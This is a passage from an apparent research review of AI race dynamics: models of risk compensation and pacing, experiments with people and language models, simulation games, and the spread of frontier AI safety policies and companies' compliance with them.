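Stafford and colleagues also show that a safety improvement can make a race between rivals more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the states' behaviour depends on the risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. Above about 20%, neither state deploys that version before mastering the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it before then only if they are level. Below about 17%, they always do. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, although a large enough advance would make it safer again. The researchers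 assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so this example isn't a worst case.

Safety advances embolden bitter enemies less, because they already deploy their most powerful versions. The commenter on trammell's post made the same point about developers who are already going as fast as they can.

A related model by Trager and four colleagues treats safety and performance as a smooth trade-off. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned this model into a web app, explains that a breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but firms then trade some of the added safety, and possibly all of it, for higher performance to beat their rivals. Safety is certain to improve only once more performance costs firms more than it is worth. The group considers a net increase in danger very unlikely in practice, because it requires both a breakthrough that helps at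 every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Stafford and colleagues' result probably depends partly on their use of fixed steps instead, since a small change in risk can move a state from one version of the technology to the next.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, gives a smaller offset. In the paper's 18-month race to build AI better than top human experts, three labs at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, that chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. On the scale used for drivers, f is about −0.3, somewhat worse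 than the −0.18 calculated for NASCAR.

### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In these models, a safety advance changes how dangerous a given action is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add a second kind of advance, which raises the level of capability that is safe to build. The two economists, writing in September 2026, ask when profit-seeking firms would voluntarily "pace the frontier", as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on labs to do.

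The model has two firms and works as follows:

- Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
- While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it is above, a disaster arrives at a hazard rate that stays the same or rises with the distance.
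- A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- A firm's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and shrink at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b.

If a firm pauses while its capability is above the threshold, the hazard continues until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level advance along the threshold at speed g. If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but firms far above it race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue anyway.

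#### A case with constant hazard

The simplest case has a constant hazard, h, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose both firms start level and exactly on it, and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, their profits grow at rate g(a − b) with no danger. Each dollar of current annual profit is then worth

1 / (r − g(a − b))

If they race, their profits grow at the full rate, a − b, but may end at any moment, so each dollar is worth

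1 / (r + h − (a − b))

Pacing pays at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The right-hand side is the growth firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.10 a year.

This only compares what the firms would earn if both paced with what they would earn if both raced. A firm might still gain by acting differently from its rival, so we need the paper's equilibrium results to work out what the firms will do. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.

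The table applies these formulas with r = 0.3, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2.

| | g | h | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 4.55 | Racing and pacing |
| A safeguard lowers the hazard | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 5.56 | Racing only |
| Safety research also speeds up | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 6.25 | 5.56 | Racing and pacing |

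A safeguard that cuts the hazard from 0.12 to 0.08 a year gives the firms a higher payoff from racing than from pacing. If they had been pacing along the threshold, the safeguard raises the chance of a disaster within ten years from zero to about 55%. If they had already been racing, it lowers that chance from about 70% to about 55%.

Raising g to 0.7 lowers the lower cutoff to 0.06 and makes pacing possible again. Firms that pace now grow at 70% of full speed, so they give up less by holding back. A better way to contain a dangerous model would lower h, and research that makes more powerful models safe to build would raise g. Both are good safety work, but only the second reduces how much growth firms give up by pacing.

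Pacing is possible in the last row but isn't guaranteed, because racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to keep racing can't end the race by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing straight away. The slowdown brings a short period of safety, but the firm loses its lead. The firms would move from racing to pacing only if each expected the other to pace.

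Below the lower cutoff, that expectation isn't enough. A firm that breaks away sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both firms were racing and earns at least as much. Threats don't solve this, because if both firms promised to pace and to race forever after any breach, the promise would hold only where pacing already paid at least as much as racing.

Above the upper cutoff, the leader does better by waiting briefly at the threshold than by racing on, even if its rival never slows. Avoiding the danger is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead that it gives up.

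Whether firms wait or race also depends on where they start. At the starting point in the table, level firms would wait at most about five and a half months for safety to catch up. If they were so far above the threshold that catching up would take longer, they would race. So a pledge to pace may fail because it comes too late, even if the same pledge would have held a year earlier.

When the hazard rises with distance, firms that care more about the future are also more inclined to pace, because racing leads them into greater danger later. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to others. But they assume that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. If a safety claim persuaded the firms in the table that the hazard was 0.08 when it was really 0.12, they would race despite the higher hazard.

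#### Hidden capabilities

Labs usually finish a model before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by assuming that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys its model, which then starts to affect profits and danger. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead its rival can't erase, because once the rival finds out, it can go no faster than full speed.

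Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay. At the starting point in the table, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 13 months. With h at 0.11, it would be about six months, because racing is then only slightly worse than pacing.

The economists conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside assessor who works inside the company (an "embedded evaluator"). The benefit depends on the rival learning what the evaluator sees. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board may make the company's models safer, but doesn't shorten the delay before a rival can respond.

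### Why the models disagree about transparency

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that showing rivals each other's capability can make a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps sustain restraint. The findings differ mostly because the models include different numbers of decisions.

In the earlier model, states choose their level of safety once. What they learn can change how hard they compete, but neither can make its caution depend on what the other does next. The firms in the later model watch each other continuously and can change speed at any time, so a firm that would otherwise race ahead knows that its rival will see it and respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when a race continues over time and agreements are possible, and that it sometimes lets states do better by responding to each other's behaviour.

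Another difference is that the one-off race ends when somebody wins, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits until a disaster, so a firm that breaks away always has future profits to lose. If one lab's next model could give it a permanent advantage, its rivals' threat to speed up later would do little to deter it, and the race would look more like a single choice with high decisiveness.

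The better model for AI therefore depends on whether labs still have time to respond to one another. Leading labs now release new AI systems several times a year and can adjust their plans in between, which favours the repeated model and greater openness. Openness would become riskier if labs believed that the next step would decide the race. A lab can't easily avoid this risk by disclosing its pace and hiding its position, because rivals who follow its progress for long enough can work out how far ahead it is.

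Publishing capability research is a stronger measure than letting rivals see how capable a model is. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs would publish with delays and keep some work private, and publication would also help foreign competitors.

### Promises backed by penalties

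Rivals could also agree in advance to take safety precautions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each developer either takes precautions throughout or ignores them. Precautions cost money and slow the developer down. A developer that ignores them moves s times as fast, but may suffer a disaster that destroys its own winnings.

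The outcome depends on that probability. Suppose s is 1.5:

- Above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%, developers choose safety without any rules.
- Between 78% and 1 − 1/s, or about 33%, developers would do better if all were safe, but they end up unsafe, because a safe developer loses the prize to an unsafe one.
- Below 33%, unsafe development pays better for everyone in the race.

Punishing all unsafe development fixes the problem in the middle range, but it also discourages risk-taking in the lowest range, where the researchers regard it as useful innovation. A regulator could avoid this only by knowing the probability of disaster in advance, and regulators usually don't know it early in a technology's development.

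Their alternative is to let developers choose whether to promise to take precautions. Two developers decide before the race, and the agreement holds only if both accept. Those who refuse can take risks without punishment. If a developer promises and then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. Punishing a cheat also slows the developer that does it, so some would rather leave the punishing to others.

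In the model, some developers promise and always cheat, and others keep a promise but race if the rival won't make one. More successful strategies spread as developers copy them. Han and colleagues found that voluntary promises with penalties produced good outcomes across all three ranges, and that promises need some form of enforcement to work. The penalty is much like signals that tie a sender's hands, because it gives a developer that means to cheat less reason to promise.

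The argument against over-regulation is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary products. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so racing can appear to benefit everyone when the risk is low. If a disaster would also harm the public, some of that racing would no longer be worthwhile, and letting developers opt out of the promise would be a serious weakness.

### The number of labs and the White House Accord

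Most of these models have two competitors, whereas several labs work at the AI frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, 2026) found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own computing power, and labs also race faster when there are more of them. A racing lab compares the value of arriving a month earlier with the extra danger. With three labs, each will accept another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. About 7.5 of those points come from the commercial prize for being ahead, 0.5 from each lab counting only its own share of the danger, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience. A rule that bound all three labs would lower the threshold to the 0.25 points from impatience.

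| Number of labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

Gan set the strength of competition to reproduce the assumed 50% for three labs, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25% instead, the prize for being ahead accounts for less than half of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

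The model also estimates how rivals respond to restraint. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe still falls only to 57%, compared with 6% if all three were bound by the same rule. Rivals don't always slow down, however. When one of the three labs holds back only slightly, the others slow down if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps by surviving, and speed up if it is worth less. Nobody has measured this ratio, so it isn't known which response to expect.

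A government might instead support the most careful lab. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this as a subsidy for one lab's computing power. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government wants, because the favoured lab no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors often reduced safety, whereas subsidising one that was much more cautious usually improved it.

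Gan applies the racing model to the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge on outside audits from September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from racing as it did before, but the Accord can still reduce risk. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would also raise the share used for capability research to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

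The 54% figure is probably too pessimistic about the labs' response. The labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on research, leaving none for customers, only because the model omits customer revenue during the race. The 4% figure is optimistic because it assumes that every lab obeys the rule. A lab could still improve its chance of winning by secretly going faster, so a common rule on speed would require the same timely information about internal progress as pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

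## Experiments on racing with people, language models and simulation games

Race models calculate what developers would do if each chose its best move. Experiments can show whether people behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by paying people to run imaginary companies in a two-player race.

### The race and its planned tests

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them at random. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more points within the round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds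 on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

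The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race under these rules, and how often people actually chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points | 56% |

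At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if they stay Safe throughout. But a single Unsafe move breaks the tie and wins the whole prize if the rival never responds, so the temptation to play Unsafe is strong even at 90% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

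The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. These players chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in choices was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for nationality, other personal characteristics and the influence that paired players have on each other.

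### A test of risk compensation

The groups also give a rough test of risk compensation if we treat the drop in maximum risk from 90% to 60% as the effect of a safeguard. To cancel the benefit, players would have had to raise their share of Unsafe choices from 56% to about 85%. The share was no higher in the 60% group than in the 90% group, so f, the measure used for drivers, is about 0. The sample is too small to rule out a rise of a few percentage points, but a rise of 29 points would have been obvious.

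Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, up from 56% when it was 60%, which offset only about 3% of the safety gain. This comparison is weaker evidence about compensation because the game limited how much players could compensate. Even a player who chose Unsafe in every round would have faced a risk of only 10%. Players could not respond by building something more dangerous, as real developers can when a safeguard is added.

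### Whether players matched each other

After the planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the moves. In their main analysis, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's last move, with a coefficient of about 0.6. This means that for a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had last chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. For example, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65%.

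The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the idea behind the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant when the analysis included players' first moves and not significant when it left them out. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

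The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments at no risk. A real lab in second place doesn't have this protection if its model fails.

People who chose Unsafe on their first move also tended to choose it later. In the fullest analysis, their odds of doing so were about a quarter higher, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

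Players seem to have matched their opponents, since they were more likely to choose Unsafe after an Unsafe move and Safe after a Safe one. If they had mostly exploited restraint, they would have chosen Unsafe more often after a Safe move. But the matching was far from complete. Another regression in the paper implies that in an average pair, a player had roughly a 60% chance of choosing Unsafe even when both had just chosen Safe, compared with nearly 70% when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

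This is weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test, since a search through any dataset will turn up some patterns by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this pattern, but the pattern's size depends on the method. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses significance. A reckless player may also provoke Unsafe moves from an opponent and then stay reckless, which makes the player look more responsive than they are. An experiment could avoid this by having a computer choose the opponent's moves at random.

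No player in the game published a safeguard or made a promise, so the game tested how players responded to a rival's actions, not its claims. Each player also saw the opponent's exact past moves, accumulated risk and progress. Real labs have to judge whether a rival follows its safety policy, so they would probably match a policy less readily than these players matched a move. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no reason to worry about an opponent's recklessness except that it might make them lose the race.

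Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. People might have gambled for the £2 even without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future versions test transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

They also built a model to explain the results, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most. When players copy success reliably, the winning strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10% it is to always play Unsafe, at 60% to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% to open with Safe and then copy the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting shares of Unsafe play as 99%, 98% and 2%. The human players showed no drop nearly that sharp. Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce the human figures only by having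 their simulated players copy success very weakly and often pick strategies at random. The race models in the previous section also have sharp thresholds, so real behaviour near them may be much less orderly than the formulas suggest.

### Language models in the same race

If language models behaved like people in these races, researchers could use them to test hundreds of safeguards cheaply. Pham and colleagues, who include both designers of the human experiment, had seven models play the game.

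The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds: 17% of the time for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56%.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it responded differently to its opponent. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move from the state of the race. The opponent's last move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People partly match a rival's caution, so anyone who tested a safeguard on GPT-5.4-nano expecting it to do the same would probably get the wrong answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opponent's last move supplied 51% of the weight, close to the human figure, but Claude chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did.

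Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. A safeguard that cut the maximum from 90% to 10% would therefore have raised its chance of a setback after winning from about zero to about 10%. Trammell's one-developer model predicts this backfire, but the human players showed no sign of it.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected earnings. Its choices also shifted by up to 34 percentage points when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. Which letter stood for Safe also affected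 its choices.

Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers varied one sentence in the prompt that described how willing a company's executive was to take risks. Models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, a difference that could be much larger than the effect of a safeguard.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither language model showed the steady increase in racing that Gan's model predicts when more labs join. But the payments also changed with the number of companies, so this is a poor test of that prediction.

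Averages can also mislead in research on military decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that their choices overlapped considerably overall. But *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), reviewing the same research, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

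### Simulation games

A game run by human facilitators can include elements such as treaties, secrets and governments, which a two-button experiment leaves out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, which can include safety work. It can keep its choices secret. The facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice. The game builds towards an AI system powerful enough to transform society, and a final roll helps determine whether that system is safe.

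Company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety was important, but often neglected it in their own research. Some ignored safety until the very end, and others tried to get governments to pay for it. Their safety claims were largely for display, which the rules made easy by letting a team announce one thing and secretly do another. Audits could have exposed this, but the teams rarely prioritized proposals for them.

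Agreements didn't hold well either. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator could ask each team in private whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. The private question may have prompted some of the cheating by presenting it as an ordinary option.

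Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. But the game was about to end when teams made this choice, so they had no future profits or reputation to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, future profits make pacing worthwhile. In some games, teams paused earlier, before anyone had reached that level of AI, and those games tended to end better.

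In the games, governments were mostly slow to act. When they did take strong measures on AI safety early on, they sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that real governments could become complacent in the same way, which would be a form of risk compensation.

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its system. Keeping research secret didn't reliably prevent these attacks, because teams often discovered the research through spying.

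These findings are best treated as ideas to test. They come from the memories of three facilitators who helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. Written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened, so the governments' slowness partly reflects the rules. Nobody ran matched games with and without a particular safeguard, so the sessions can suggest how a safeguard might fail but can't measure its effect.

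### Surveys about safeguards and regulation

To isolate the effect of a safety announcement, researchers would need to randomize who sees it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used this kind of design with AI researchers and members of the public. It asked them to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model has experiences of its own. Different groups read about a project with safeguards, one without them, or a neutral version, then said how strongly they supported it.

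This design can show whether safeguards make a project more acceptable, including to people who might work on it. Approval could affect how fast a company moves, since a project is easier to continue when staff and the public accept it. But the survey didn't ask anyone to decide how fast to develop a model or how long to test it, and its scenario was about an AI system's possible experiences rather than the danger of a race. Even a large difference between the groups wouldn't show how a rival company would respond to the same announcement.

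Public opinion could also limit how far a government relaxes when companies announce safeguards. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of regulatory schemes with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred schemes that put safety ahead of innovation, and they preferred governments to private bodies to be in charge. A government that left safety to the companies would therefore go against these preferences. The experiment did not vary what companies said about their own safety, so the preferences might weaken if people first read that a company had tested its models thoroughly.

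## Published safety policies: how they spread and whether companies kept them

Frontier safety policies are if-then rules that developers publish for their most capable models. They are the clearest case of a visible safeguard spreading through the AI industry. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. No law required the first companies to publish these policies, so their early adoption is useful evidence on whether companies match their rivals' safeguards.

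### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Days later, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below the thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and they could withhold some details if publishing them would be dangerous or reveal too much commercial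 information.

In February 2025, just before the French summit, Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also signed (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

| Date | New policies | Total | Government action around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 | White House commitments, July 2023 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 | First AI safety summit, in Britain, November 2023 |
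| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | 11 | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| By December 2025 | Nvidia | 12 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |

The March 2025 total comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that METR keeps up to date. The December total comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

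Twelve companies, or 60% of those that signed the Seoul commitments, eventually published a safety policy as promised, though some were late. In late 2025, METR listed Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and three Chinese developers as having published no policy. Of the other two signatories, IBM had summarised its existing rules and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

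Policies then seem to have stopped spreading among leading developers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine of these developers. Five had published a policy, and all five were already among METR's twelve. Mistral and three Chinese developers still had none. Companies with policies kept rewriting them. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

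### What the policies share

METR compared the twelve policies and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
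| Rules on when to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised safeguards, oversight and updates. Fewer promised anything that could stop a product, and four set no conditions for halting development. Five policies don't commit the company to tests that bring out a model's abilities, and underestimating those abilities would make every other promise easier to keep.

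The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's policy also covers harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Cohere's mostly covers more common harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

The policies also differ in how they measure danger. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the standard from weakening as models improve. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors, so the standard could weaken for everyone at once.

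### Matching rivals or responding to governments

Supporters of these policies hope for a "race to the top", in which one company's higher standard pushes its rivals to match it. The first three policies fit this idea best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete directly, and within eight months all three had published policies that tie stronger protections to dangerous capabilities.

Some of the wording is also similar. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain biological or similar weapons. OpenAI's comparable threshold covers models that give meaningful help to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have listened to the same experts. METR's original proposal could also explain why the policies share a structure.

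But governments were pressing for safety measures throughout this period. Two months before publishing its policy, Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google and four other companies in promising the White House to test their models and report the results. OpenAI's policy came a month after the British summit, and Google DeepMind's came just before the Seoul summit. The order of adoption therefore can't show how much each company was responding to its rivals.

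The later policies look more like a response to the Seoul deadline. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies. An entry in its index dated 8 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, listed policies from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have copied Anthropic's policy at any time in the previous year, but they seem to have published their own only when a promise to governments was falling due.

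Even so, a company may have signed at Seoul because its rivals were signing, which would be a form of matching. Magic is a better example of a company acting without the deadline, because it published a policy in 2024 but didn't sign the commitments until February 2025. Nvidia's case is harder to interpret, because it signed in February 2025 and published later that year, when California and the European Union were also turning policies like these into legal requirements.

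Anthropic's example may still have influenced later adopters through governments. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping, which the early policies already contained. Governments could ask every company for these things more easily once a few companies had promised them. If so, both explanations are partly right, because the early policies gave governments something to ask for and governments got slower companies to act.

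A race to the top should also make policies stronger, but the evidence for this is weaker. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies had not adopted many of their rivals' stronger promises.

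The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best practices would have scored 75% on governance, but the median score was 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Appointing one doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty can't explain why so few companies had copied this. Anthropic has since loosened its central promise, citing its competitors.

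### Whether companies kept the White House commitments

The promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 have had the most systematic check. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments were:

- testing models by trying to make them misbehave, known as red-teaming;
- sharing information about risks;
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
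- rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
- marking AI-generated content;
- reporting publicly what models can and can't do;
- researching risks to society;
- using AI to address major social problems.

Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on excerpts from the commitments. They searched documents each company had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find more. A company earned a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met.

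OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which reviewed the study. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged a little over half.

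The wording also made some of these promises easy to keep. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, so it didn't cover a new model slightly behind the best available. The September version was broader, covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

### Why disclosure is a poor measure of risk-taking

The low average score for protecting model weights (17%) could reflect secrecy rather than poor security, because the study was based on public documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its security because a detailed description would help thieves. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect, so the promise may have been irrelevant to them.

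A company that takes large risks can also score well. A company earns the same point for documenting its red-teaming whether the work took two days or six months. OpenAI had the best score, for example, but testers reportedly had only days to test its later model o3.

A company can become more open while taking more risk. Suppose it releases two models one year, tests each for ten weeks and publishes a report on each. The next year it releases four models and again publishes a report on each, but tests each for only five weeks. Outsiders then have twice as many reports, about models that were tested for half as long.

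Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group, because they scored only companies that had signed, and they had no scores from before July 2023. Earlier signatories tended to do better, but several were also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to test models and write reports.

### Whether companies followed their own policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, looks more directly at what companies do. Its summer 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June, including survey answers from five companies. Seven experts graded each company's written policy separately from the risk assessments it had carried out.

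| Company | Safety policy | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (no published policy) | D− or F | F |

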